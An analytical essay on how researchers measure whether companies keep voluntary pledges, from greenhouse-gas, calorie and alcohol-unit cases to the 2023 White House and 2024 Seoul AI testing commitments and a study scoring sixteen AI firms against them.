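# Measuring whether companies keep voluntary commitments, and what the methods say about AI capability testing

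## What is promised and what counts as keeping it

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a company's public promise to do something the law does not require. Companies have pledged to cut pollution, test chemicals for toxicity, reduce greenhouse gas emissions and, since 2023, test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. "Voluntary" here refers only to legal obligation. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, a review of environmental programmes, count a programme as voluntary if the law does not require firms to join, even if the people a firm depends on push it hard to do so.

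Such programmes are most common in environmental policy. In *Motivating Without Mandates*, Coglianese and Nash (2016) estimate that there are perhaps 200 in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. Governments write the terms of some programmes and invite firms to join. They negotiate others with firms, and trade associations also write their own.

Companies sign voluntary commitments for mixed reasons. Some promised changes save money anyway, such as reducing a factory's energy waste. Others please customers or fit the managers' beliefs. Fear of regulation also seems to weigh heavily. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Harrison, 2002) cites a European Commission survey in which roughly two thirds of industry respondents named avoiding or postponing regulation as the most important benefit of a voluntary agreement. Customers and regulators cannot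 easily see how a firm behaves, so they reward membership, and a firm that joins and then does nothing can enjoy the same reputation as one that keeps its promises. Potoski and Prakash call this shirking, and name outside audits, disclosure and penalties as the remedies. Many pledges lack these remedies. Of 137 voluntary agreements in another Commission study that Harrison cites, 118 did not require firms to report the results of their monitoring.

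Governments ask for pledges because they are quick to set up. An agency can often do so without going to the legislature, and firms can choose the cheapest way to do what they promised. In *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, Lyon and Maxwell (2007) treat government-run programs as modest subsidies for use when there is political opposition, but acknowledge that the evidence often shows little impact on the firms that join. Coglianese and Nash worry that a pledge can give the impression that somebody is dealing with the problem, and so reduce the pressure on politicians to regulate.

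### Five things a study can measure

"Did the company keep its promise?" can mean several things. For example, a chain of bakeries might promise to cut the bread it throws away by half within three years.

1. A promise made. The chain signs the pledge and announces it. A study at this level counts signatures.
2. A document published. The chain puts a waste policy on its website. Anyone can download it and check the date and the contents.
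3. An activity carried out. Every evening, staff weigh the unsold loaves and set them aside for a food bank. The chain can pass level two and fail here: the policy may sit on the website for years while no shop owns a set of scales.
4. A result achieved. The chain throws away half as much bread as before. Staff may weigh every loaf and still miss this, if the food bank collects only on Tuesdays.
5. A result caused by the promise. The chain throws away less bread than it would have without the pledge. If flour doubled in price and every bakery in town baked less, waste may have halved with no help from the pledge at all.

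A company can reach a later level without passing through every earlier one. If flour were expensive enough, the chain could hit its target without ever weighing a loaf. Which level counts as keeping a promise also depends on what the company promised. A chain that promised only to publish a waste policy has kept its word at level two, however much it throws away.

Levels two to four concern follow-through, the degree to which a company did what it promised, whatever its reasons. Level five concerns the pledge's effect, the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the pledge. A pledge can have little effect even if it is kept, or a large effect even if it is broken. A chain that promised to halve its waste and cut it by 40 percent has broken its promise, but if it would otherwise have cut nothing, the pledge had a large effect.

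Disclosure is what a company publishes about its conduct, as distinct from the conduct itself. The bakery's annual waste report, for example, is disclosure about how much bread it throws away.

A baseline is the year or level from which a promised change is measured. If a bakery chain that promised to cut food waste picks as its baseline a year when a faulty oven ruined tonnes of bread, it can report a large cut without changing its practices.

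The counterfactual is what would have happened without the pledge. Nobody can observe it, so researchers estimate it, for instance from data on bakeries that did not sign.

Self-selection means that companies choose whether to sign, so signers may differ from non-signers before they sign. Bakeries that already bake to order can promise low waste without changing anything, and a careless comparison would attribute their low waste to the pledge.

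These choices can greatly reduce a headline figure. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by the end of 1992 and 50 percent by the end of 1995. By 1995 the total had fallen by 55 percent, and the agency cited the programme as a success. Harrison calculates that the fall was 40 percent after excluding cuts made before the programme began. Companies that signed account for 27 percentage points of that, and only 9 of those points (11 with 1990 as the baseline) exceed what they would have cut at the non-signers' pace. Self-selection may explain some of this remaining difference, because the firms with the largest releases were already under the most public pressure and were the most likely to join. Harrison puts the programme's own contribution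 at less than 11 percent.

### Symbolic adoption

A company that adopts a policy on paper but doesn't change its practice has passed level two and failed level three. Researchers who study organisations call this symbolic adoption, or decoupling, and trace the idea to the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). In *Institutionalized Organizations*, they distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, programmes and written rules) from its day-to-day work. They argued that organisations often adopt structure because society expects it, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so whether or not the work improves. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which a firm needs in order to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces it.

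Rules that an organisation adopts for the sake of outsiders may fit its work badly, so the organisation lets its practice diverge from them. Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to minimise inspection and let performance data drop out of sight, because close inspection would expose the gap. They thought outsiders would mostly accept credentials and vague goals at face value. If they are right, good records will be scarcest in the cases where researchers most want them. They did not consider the gap fraudulent, since people inside such organisations often act in good faith and get the work done informally.

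That theory drew mainly on schools, and business researchers later applied it to company data. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 544 plans by large US corporations to buy back their own shares. Investors tend to welcome the announcement of a plan, and nothing obliges the company to carry it out. In the five years after adopting a plan, companies bought an average of 9 percent a year of the shares available under it, or less than half in total. Companies bought less if their chief executive had more power over the board, or if they had board ties to firms that had left their own plans unfulfilled. Westphal and Zajac also report, from their earlier work on long-term incentive plans for executives, that in 54 percent of cases the company never granted any shares under the plan. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive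 Plans*, found that early adopters were more likely to be serious about their plans, while later ones may have been seeking legitimacy.

A gap between policy and practice can arise without anyone planning it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations. They found that when a firm's response to outside pressure developed locally, without coordination across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or could arise unplanned. Bromley and Powell describe a second kind of gap in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, where the organisation does what its policy prescribes but the link between the activity and the goal is unclear. In AI, the equivalent would be a developer that runs every test it promised, when the tests are poor at revealing whether a model is dangerous.

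### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the US government announced that seven companies had agreed to eight commitments. A notice from the American National Standards Institute, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

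The first and sixth of the eight commitments matter most for capability testing. In the July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the first commits companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The areas to test include whether a model can help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, its cyber capabilities, and its capacity to copy itself. The sixth commits companies to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the company's safety evaluations and adversarial testing, but include dangerous-capability results only to the extent that disclosing them is responsible.

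The two versions of the commitments define "within scope" differently. The July text covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the company's own best. If IBM had released a model that was its strongest yet but weaker than GPT-4, only the September version would have covered it. Neither version covers a model weaker than one the same company already sells, however widely people use it. The September version also softens the red-teaming clause, so that companies need to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

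The timing is also loose. The government's September announcement describes testing before release, but the red-teaming clause gives no date and the reporting clause sets no deadline. A company that publishes its report three months after launch has arguably kept that commitment as written. Researchers who later scored companies against the eight commitments had to settle such questions themselves. Both sides presented the arrangement as temporary. The government called it a bridge to government action, and the companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

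### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: the seven original signatories of July 2023, plus Cohere and IBM. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025.

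The Seoul commitments, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeat most of the White House list and go further. Signatories promise to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to check whether a model has crossed them. They commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below the thresholds. Governments and other trusted parties should have a say in the thresholds, but each company sets its own and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them.

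All this goes into a safety framework, a company's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Twelve of the twenty signatories had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Some already had a framework before Seoul, so the pledge cannot have caused them to adopt one. OpenAI had adopted its framework the year before, as the company's Anna Makanju noted in the government's press release.

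Signatories also promise to be publicly transparent about how they do all this, except where it "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". In practice the company decides what the exception covers, and an outsider who finds a gap in a report cannot tell whether the company justifiably withheld information or never ran the test.

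| Promise | Level | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team major new models (White House) | Activity | Only what the company or its outside testers disclose |
| Publish a report for each significant release in scope (White House) | Document | Whether a report exists and when it appeared; scope is open to argument |
| Assess risks before deployment (Seoul) | Activity | Only what the company or its outside testers disclose |
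| Set thresholds for intolerable risk (Seoul) | Document | Yes, by reading the framework |
| Publish a framework by the summit in France (Seoul) | Document | Yes, including the date |
| Do not develop or deploy if risks stay above the thresholds (Seoul) | Activity | Releases are visible; the risk judgement and unreleased models are not |
| Be publicly transparent about all of this (Seoul) | Document | In part; the company applies the exceptions |

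The promise to hold back a dangerous model is the strongest in either text and among the hardest to check. Outsiders may never hear about a model that a company shelves, and if the company releases it, they can't tell from the release whether the company judged the risk acceptable or never made that judgement.

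## Company reports checked against independent records

Most of what outsiders know about a pledge comes from the company that made it. Because the company chooses what to report, it can mislead readers without writing anything false, and reading the report more closely rarely helps. Researchers therefore look for a second record of the same conduct, one that someone else keeps or that the company must file for another purpose. If a bakery chain reports that it has halved its waste, for example, its waste collector may charge by weight and still have invoices that researchers could check against the claim.

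### Electric utilities and the greenhouse gas registry

Under section 1605(b) of the Energy Policy Act of 1992, the US Department of Energy ran a registry where companies could voluntarily report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. The rules were loose. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), a press release on an early version of the main study of the registry, a company could report on its whole business or on single projects. It could also measure cuts against either a hypothetical baseline or a past one, which could be any year from 1987 to 1990 or the average of those years.

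A hypothetical utility emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It refits an old plant, which saves 200,000 tonnes, and opens a new one that emits 1 million. If it reports only the refit, it can truthfully claim a cut of 200,000 tonnes, although its total emissions have risen by 800,000. It can also claim a company-wide cut by comparing its emissions with an estimate of what they would otherwise have been. If that estimate is 11.5 million tonnes, the utility can report its actual 10.8 million as a cut of 700,000.

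NRDC, an American environmental campaign group, counted 100 power companies that by 1999 had reported reductions from more than 450 projects, while the industry's carbon dioxide emissions were 20.3 percent above their 1990 level. Industry totals don't show whether the reporting companies' own emissions rose, because the growth might have come from companies that reported nothing.

Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared electric utilities' reported reductions with their actual emissions, which can be calculated from the detailed fuel data that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission requires utilities to file. The early version of the study covered eight years and 550 reports to the registry. The utility's emissions had risen in 323 of those cases (59 percent). As a group, participants reported reductions while their emissions rose, and the utilities that stayed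 out of the registry cut theirs. Lyon blamed the reporting rules, saying in the press release that "the problem is not that companies are lying."

The non-participants had not necessarily tried harder. They tended to be smaller and were not growing rapidly, while participants faced rising demand, and a growing utility may emit more even if it runs every plant more cleanly. Carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of output, is a fairer test of effort because it accounts for growth. Kim and Lyon found that joining the registry had no significant effect on carbon intensity either. This second finding is less secure than the first because another team found support for the registry's effectiveness, as Bui and Kapon (2011) point out in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*. They add that studies of voluntary programmes often conflict because they use different outcomes, weak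 data or samples skewed by self-selection. This disagreement does not affect the gap between what the utilities reported and what they emitted.

In *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, Kim and Lyon (2014) re-examined the participants one by one and found that many had overstated their reductions, but many others had understated them. They argue that a growing utility has reason to exaggerate because it needs permits and goodwill from regulators, while a utility with low profits may play down green spending that its shareholders would resent. Growth, deregulation and low profits under deregulation all significantly affected whether a utility overstated or understated its reductions, and outside scrutiny weakened the effects of growth and profits. Readers therefore can't correct such reports by subtracting a fixed percentage from every claim.

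In 2006 the department changed its guidelines to require companywide figures. Kim and Lyon thought this would make greenwashing harder, but that only mandatory reporting to a consistent standard would solve the problem. The registry never offered the reward its designers intended. According to *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (Lewis, 2025), the government had promised transferable credits for real reductions, but the department concluded in 2005 that it had no authority to award them. In May 2025 the department proposed to rescind the reporting rules.

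### Food companies and 6.4 trillion calories

Sixteen American food and drink manufacturers, including Coca-Cola, Kellogg, Kraft and PepsiCo, pledged through the Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation to sell 1 trillion fewer calories a year than in 2007 by 2012, and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, a review of such schemes, dates the initiative to October 2009 and the formal agreement to May 2010, so the baseline was more than two years old when the companies signed.

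Slining, Ng and Popkin (2012), in *Food Companies' Calorie-Reduction Pledges to Improve U.S. Diet*, calculated that the target of 1.5 trillion calories was only 2.2 percent of what the sixteen companies sold in 2007, or about 14 calories a day for each American.

The same three researchers evaluated the pledge with money from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, and chose not to use the companies' own sales data. They used checkout scanner records of every barcode sold at participating shops in 52 major markets, and matched each barcode to its nutrition label to get calories. Those records left out Walmart and the warehouse clubs, which sell a large share of American groceries, so the researchers also used a panel of more than 50,000 households that scanned their purchases at home. The companies only confirmed which products were theirs.

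In *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge*, Ng, Slining and Popkin (2014) reported that the companies sold 6.4 trillion fewer calories in 2012 than in 2007, a 10.6 percent drop that was more than six times the interim target. Sales of the pledged brands fell by 78 calories per person per day. Sales of other national brands fell by only 11 calories, and sales of supermarkets' own brands fell by a similar amount.

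The size of the drop depends on using a consistent baseline. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Major Food, Beverage Companies Remove 6.4 Trillion Calories from U.S. Marketplace* (2014) gives the companies' sales as 60.4 trillion calories in 2007 and 54 trillion in 2012. The researchers' earlier paper put the 2007 figure at 67.3 trillion. Subtracting the 2012 figure from that older baseline would give a drop of 13.3 trillion, about twice the published one. An error in the sales estimates affects the drop much less if it is the same in both years.

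On these figures, the companies had exceeded their promise several times over and had apparently done far better than their competitors. A companion study with the same main title, *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge* (Ng and Popkin, 2014), undercut the second conclusion. It examined purchases by households with children from 2000 to 2012. It estimated the trend from 2000 to 2007, adjusted for the recession, food prices and population changes, and compared later purchases with what the trend implied. Purchases of packaged calories had been falling well before the pledge. If the sixteen companies' earlier trend had continued, households would have bought 42 fewer calories per person per day from them in 2012 than they actually did. Purchases of competing brands and supermarkets' own brands fell by more than their earlier trends implied.

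This does not show that the pledge slowed the decline. Trends often flatten as the easy changes run out, and the study's "after" period begins in 2008, before the companies made the pledge. The companion study also covers only households with children, so its 42 calories can't simply be subtracted from the 78. But the evidence does remove the main reason for crediting the pledge with the fall. Although the companies followed through very well, there is no sign that the pledge had a positive effect.

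The pledge's partner organisation kept the simpler story. In its page *Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation*, the Partnership for a Healthier America credits the companies with removing 6.4 trillion calories and exceeding their pledge by more than 400 percent, and mentions an award it gave them in 2016. (The total is more than four times the 2015 target, so it exceeds it by about 330 percent.)

### A billion units of alcohol

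British health advice measures alcohol in units of 10 millilitres of pure alcohol. In 2012, as part of a government partnership with business called the Public Health Responsibility Deal, 33 drinks producers, retailers and trade bodies pledged to take a billion units a year off the UK market by December 2015, mainly by offering weaker drinks. The target was about 2 percent of the 52 billion units sold in 2011.

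In the Department of Health's *Responsibility Deal* (2014), officials announced that the industry had passed the target two years early. Total sales had fallen by 1.9 billion units between 2011 and 2013, and the officials attributed 1.3 billion of that to weaker drinks. To separate strength from volume, they held the amount of each type of drink at its 2011 level and changed only its average strength:

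change in units = sum over drink types of (2011 volume × (2013 strength − 2011 strength))

Beer made up 1.2 billion of the 1.3 billion units. Drinkers bought about 4.25 billion litres of it in 2011, and its average strength fell from 4.42 to 4.14 percent by 2013. On that volume, a drop of 0.28 percentage points equals about 12 million litres of pure alcohol, or 1.2 billion units.

The officials' first report, eight months earlier, had put the 2011 strength at 4.21 percent, not 4.42. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, then revised the volume of beer sold in 2011 down from 4.48 to 4.25 billion litres, with little change to the alcohol it contained, which raised the calculated average strength. Mostly because of this revision, the estimated saving for the pledge's first year rose from 253 million units to 1,111 million. On the original baseline, the fall to 4.14 percent would have saved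 only about 300 million units.

Holmes, Angus and Meier (2015) argued in *UK alcohol industry's 'billion units pledge'* that 870 million of the 1.3 billion units came from a change in how the tax authority recorded beer. The department's officials had described the new data as more accurate. They gave the old and new volumes but not the reason for the revision, so readers couldn't tell whether beer had really weakened after 2011 or the records had changed. Holmes and colleagues also cite a figure that supports the department. An industry handbook puts average beer strength at 4.48 percent in 2010, which is closer to the revised 2011 figure than to the original, though the handbook may use different data.

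Holmes and colleagues also objected to the formula because it assumes that people drink the same amount of beer after the beer gets weaker. Someone who goes from ten pints at 4.4 percent to eleven pints at 4.1 percent is drinking more alcohol, but the formula counts the change as a reduction in alcohol.

The officials also listed other possible causes. In 2011 the government had raised the tax on strong beer and cut it on weak beer, which gave brewers a reason to sell weaker beer with or without a pledge. Beer had also been getting weaker for years, from 4.57 percent in 2000 to 4.48 percent in 2010. That trend is too slow to matter much, since two more years of it would have removed fewer than 80 million units. The tax change is harder to dismiss, and they made no adjustment for it.

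Another complaint was about a mismatch between sources. The tax authority charges duty on wine and cider by volume, so the officials took the strength of those drinks from market research, which covered less of the market in 2013 than in 2011. This probably had little effect on the headline figure, because the beer estimate came entirely from tax records.

According to Holmes and colleagues, the original plan was to analyse all drinks together, and the switch to separate categories came after public health members resigned from the group overseeing the evaluation. Under the original plan, the first report would have shown 359 million units added to the market instead of 253 million removed. In the second report, the choice of method made little difference.

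The replies mostly addressed motives and the size of the achievement, and none explained the change in the beer records. In the Morning Advertiser's *Drinks industry alcohol unit pledge 'flawed', researchers claim* (2015), Brigid Simmonds of the British Beer and Pub Association defended the official method and said that statisticians "have to take a view" about other influences. The Portman Group, an industry body, called the article poorly evidenced and pointed out that the Department of Health had verified the 1.3 billion figure. In The Grocer's *Focus on alcohol p2*, the department said it had used the most accurate data available at the time.

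The evaluation was also less independent than its use of tax data suggests. *The UK government's relationship with the alcohol industry* (Brown, 2015) quotes the resignation letter of Mark Bellis, the public health professor who chaired the oversight group. He complained that the Portman Group had received data without telling him and had asked at least twice for it to be revisited. The Portman Group replied that it had commissioned the market research, that the first dataset was incomplete, and that it had left Bellis out of the emails by mistake. This problem, too, probably has little effect on the headline figure, because the evaluation did not take the strength of beer from the disputed data. Brown directs the Institute of Alcohol Studies, which had refused to join the Responsibility Deal, and Meier sat on its scientific advisory board.

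Holmes and colleagues doubted that anyone could measure the pledge's effect with the data available, and did not conclude that it had failed. They recommended replacing the billion-unit target with things outsiders could check, such as which products a company had weakened, by how much, and how many it sold. Many signatories reported nothing so specific. Bacardi Brown-Forman Brands, for example, wrote that it had reduced the strength of "some products".

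### How a true figure misleads

The baseline gives a company the most room to make its progress look better, because a single past year doesn't show whether the figure was already rising or falling. The food companies' drop from 2007 was real, but interpreting it required purchase data from earlier years. The utilities could choose their own baseline year. An honest baseline can also be revised later, as the beer figures were, and the full revision counts towards the result. Companies and governments can limit these problems by fixing the baseline when they sign and publishing data from several earlier years.

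A company also decides which of its activities to report. When a utility reports only its best project, or a distiller mentions only "some products", readers can't tell from the report how much of the business was left out. Companywide reporting avoids this problem.

The same conduct can look better or worse depending on whether it is measured as a total or a ratio, so a company that chooses its measure after seeing the results can usually find a flattering one. If a utility generates 20 percent more electricity and emits 10 percent more carbon dioxide, its total emissions have risen but its emissions per unit of electricity have fallen by 8 percent. Only total emissions matter for the climate, even where a ratio is the fairer test of effort. The sixteen food companies' sales fell by 10.6 percent in total and by roughly 14 percent per person, because the population grew by about 4 percent.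 Average beer strength is also a ratio, and it can fall while people drink more alcohol.

### AI companies' answers about their own testing

AI companies have given several accounts of how they kept their promises. In 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories of the White House commitments what they had done, and six answered. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, emailed signatories of those commitments and of the AI election accord. Technology companies had signed the accord at the Munich Security Conference that February, promising to combat deceptive AI content in the year's elections. The center asked what each company had done about each numbered commitment, and said it would judge whether they had kept their commitments from their replies and earlier public statements.

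Many of the answers had little to do with capability testing. Arm, a chip designer that had signed only the election accord, described its work on standards for tracing where digital content comes from. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, pointed to an update on its election preparations. Such claims can often be checked. Amazon (2025), for example, told the center that its image generator attaches metadata showing each picture's origin, and anyone with access to the generator can test this by making a picture and inspecting its metadata.

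Amazon's account of its testing can't be checked this way, because it doesn't name the tests, date them or give a result. The company wrote only that it did "extensive in-house testing across a range of threat domains" while building its Nova models. Google's reply is easier to assess because it addressed each commitment separately. Under the promise to red-team its models, Google first listed a $10 million fund for outside safety research, then described its work on election queries. It gave one sentence to its continuing red-teaming of frontier models on misuse, societal risks and national security. Like the utilities with their projects, Google chose what to list. The fund may be valuable, but readers can't tell from it whether Google tested a particular model before releasing it.

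| Statement about testing | Who outside the company could confirm it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon tested its Nova models in-house | Nobody, from the reply alone | Which tests, when, and with what results |
| Amazon developed red-teaming methods with other companies, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | The other companies, which Amazon did not name | Whether Amazon applied the methods to each model before release |
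| Google red-teams its frontier models continually | Nobody, from the reply alone | Which models, which dangers, and what Google found |
| Google helped set up a $10 million safety research fund | The other funders and the researchers who received grants | Whether Google tested its own models |
| Meta does not specifically test for self-replication | Nobody, but Meta had little reason to invent it | How well its other tests cover the same danger |

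Meta gave the last of these answers to a journalist. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman observed in Transformer's review of the first year, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a capability the commitments specifically mention. A Meta spokesperson confirmed this for Meta, and said that the company did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. This specific question produced more information than the general invitations had. The answer is also more credible than most because it did not help Meta's reputation.

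Stein-Perlman had more success where companies publish their terms. The White House signatories had promised to reward outsiders for finding flaws, and anyone can read the rules of the resulting programmes. He found that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, and that those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. He had no comparable way to check the companies' internal tests. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, similarly complained that outsiders know neither the results of red-teaming nor exactly what the companies test for.

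The G7 countries have tried a more standardised form of self-reporting. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has published developers' answers to a common questionnaire about the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code for companies that build advanced AI. Some questions cover how developers test for risks. Because everyone answers the same questions, readers can compare developers and notice what one has left out. But the developers write the answers themselves, so a claim to have tested a model before release still needs outside confirmation, just as it does in an email to the Brennan Center.

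## Scores given to published documents

The companies that answered the Brennan Center chose what to write about, so their answers are hard to compare. Researchers can avoid this by writing the questions themselves and looking for answers in documents the companies have already published. They draw up a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with a rule for scoring each one, and give each company an overall score, which depends on many small decisions about what to count.

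### From eight commitments to 480 scores

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. They first split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The red-teaming commitment, for instance, became three indicators: whether the company attacks its own models, whether it brings in outside experts to do so, and whether the tests cover all the dangers the commitment lists, from biological weapons to a model's ability to copy itself.

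Next they gathered documents, such as blog posts, technical reports, safety frameworks and usage policies. To catch what they missed, they used a script to query the AI search engine Perplexity about what each company had done under each indicator since the start of 2023, and they read the pages it found. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored news reports, leaks and outside analysis. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model on that date.

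Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators takes 480 scores. Two of the four authors independently scored all 480. They gave a 1 if the documents showed that the company had done what the indicator describes and a 0 otherwise, and noted a source and a quotation. When the two disagreed, all four discussed the case and settled on a score. A company's total is the share of the 30 indicators it passed, so every indicator counts equally.

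OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30, or 83 percent, and Apple last with 4, or 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Apple signed a year after the first group, so it had only five months to publish anything before the cut-off. The gap between the first two groups is harder to explain by time, since both had more than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues suspect self-selection, meaning that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better.

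At best, the scores measure whether companies did what they pledged. They can't show whether the pledge changed anything, partly because the search window opens more than six months before the first company signed, so a company could earn a point for something it was already doing.

### The indicators on testing

Three of the 30 indicators ask whether a company red-teams its models, and two more ask whether it publishes what its tests found.

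| Indicator | Companies that passed | Number out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | 7 |
| External red-teaming | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability | 8 |
| Red-teaming covers all the listed dangers | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| Publishes its safety evaluations | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 5 |
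| Publishes results of adversarial testing | Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | 5 |

That makes 27 passes out of a possible 80, or 34 percent, compared with an average of 57 percent on the other 25 indicators. The overall average therefore overstates how well the companies did on testing, partly because it includes some very easy points. For example, all sixteen companies passed the indicator for reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues remark that the market already rewards such reporting.

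Every score has a published reason, so readers can check the marking. Adobe red-teams Firefly, its image generator, but got a zero for internal red-teaming because its documents don't make clear which risks the tests cover. The zero is strict but defensible, because the commitment names the areas to test.

Amazon's zero for external red-teaming is harder to defend. It was given because the search found no relevant evidence, yet according to the adversarial testing entry in the same table, Amazon reported using external red-teaming. Amazon was denied the adversarial testing point because it did not publish the results. It also failed the indicator on covering all the dangers, because there was no evidence that it tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. Anthropic passed that indicator for red-teaming in "national security, CBRN, trust and safety" (CBRN stands for chemical, biological,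 radiological and nuclear), a list that doesn't mention self-replication either. Another entry records that Anthropic did test for self-replication, so the point may well be right even though the stated reason is insufficient. IBM received the point for publishing results of adversarial tests but neither point for red-teaming, which is nearly the same activity. Perhaps its tests did not cover the dangers named in the red-teaming indicators.

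An error in one indicator would change a company's overall score by just 3.3 percentage points. But the three red-teaming indicators are the study's only evidence of whether companies ran the tests, and an error in one of them changes a company's red-teaming score by a third.

### What a zero means

Companies got a zero whenever the search didn't find enough evidence. For ten of Adobe's 19 zeros, the scorers noted that they found nothing relevant. In those cases, Adobe may have done nothing, done the work without publishing anything, or published something that the search missed. Wang and colleagues complain that companies bury documents several layers deep on their websites and often take them down. For the other nine zeros, the scorers found something but judged it insufficient.

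Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without leaving public evidence. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, requires companies to publish anything. They defend their approach by pointing out that the companies made these promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency. They also think it fair to count only what companies publish deliberately, because each company can then raise its own score by publishing more. They believe most companies could do so without harming themselves. Their best evidence comes from the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Companies have an obvious reason for secrecy here, but for every indicator under that commitment, at least one company had published enough to pass.

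This is a good argument for publishing more, but a zero still isn't evidence of a broken promise. The 53 percent is best read as the share of the commitments for which a diligent outsider could find support in the companies' own documents. A pass is also limited evidence, because Wang and colleagues assumed the documents were accurate and gave credit for steps in the right direction even when the company was also doing something that worked against them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator for sharing information with the government, by signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Such an agreement is strong evidence that a company intends to share information, but it doesn't show what the institute received.

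Wang and colleagues found that some companies had assessed their own work too generously. Salesforce said it encouraged outsiders to report flaws through its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find security problems. It got no point because it did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems. Meta said it shared information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting, and wanted evidence of sharing beyond what was publicly available.

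### Points for promises that did not apply

The companies scored highest by far on watermarking, the promise to mark AI-made sound and pictures so that people can recognise them, with an average of 92 percent. However, eight of the sixteen companies made no models that produce sound or pictures and got full marks automatically. The other eight averaged about 84 percent.

The eight companies without such models each received four points for keeping a promise that didn't apply to them, or 32 points in total. Removing those 32 scores lowers the overall average from 53 to 50 percent. Anthropic, one of the eight, drops from 80 to 77 percent, level with Google.

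On model-weight security, companies did not benefit in the same way from having little to do with the commitment. Wang and colleagues note that it made little sense for signatories that largely don't develop models, but eleven companies scored zero on it, according to the paper's text. Palantir is one of the eleven, yet it has full marks in the paper's score table. The average for the commitment is 17 percent if Palantir scored zero and 23 percent if it received full marks.

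Splitting a promise into indicators can also change what it requires. Under the White House text, companies could either set up a bounty programme for AI flaws or add AI systems to a programme they already had. Wang and colleagues scored each option as a separate indicator, so Adobe got one point out of two for adding its AI systems to its existing programme, as the text allowed. The average score on this commitment was 34 percent, but it would have been 50 percent if either option had earned full marks.

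### Weights and disagreements

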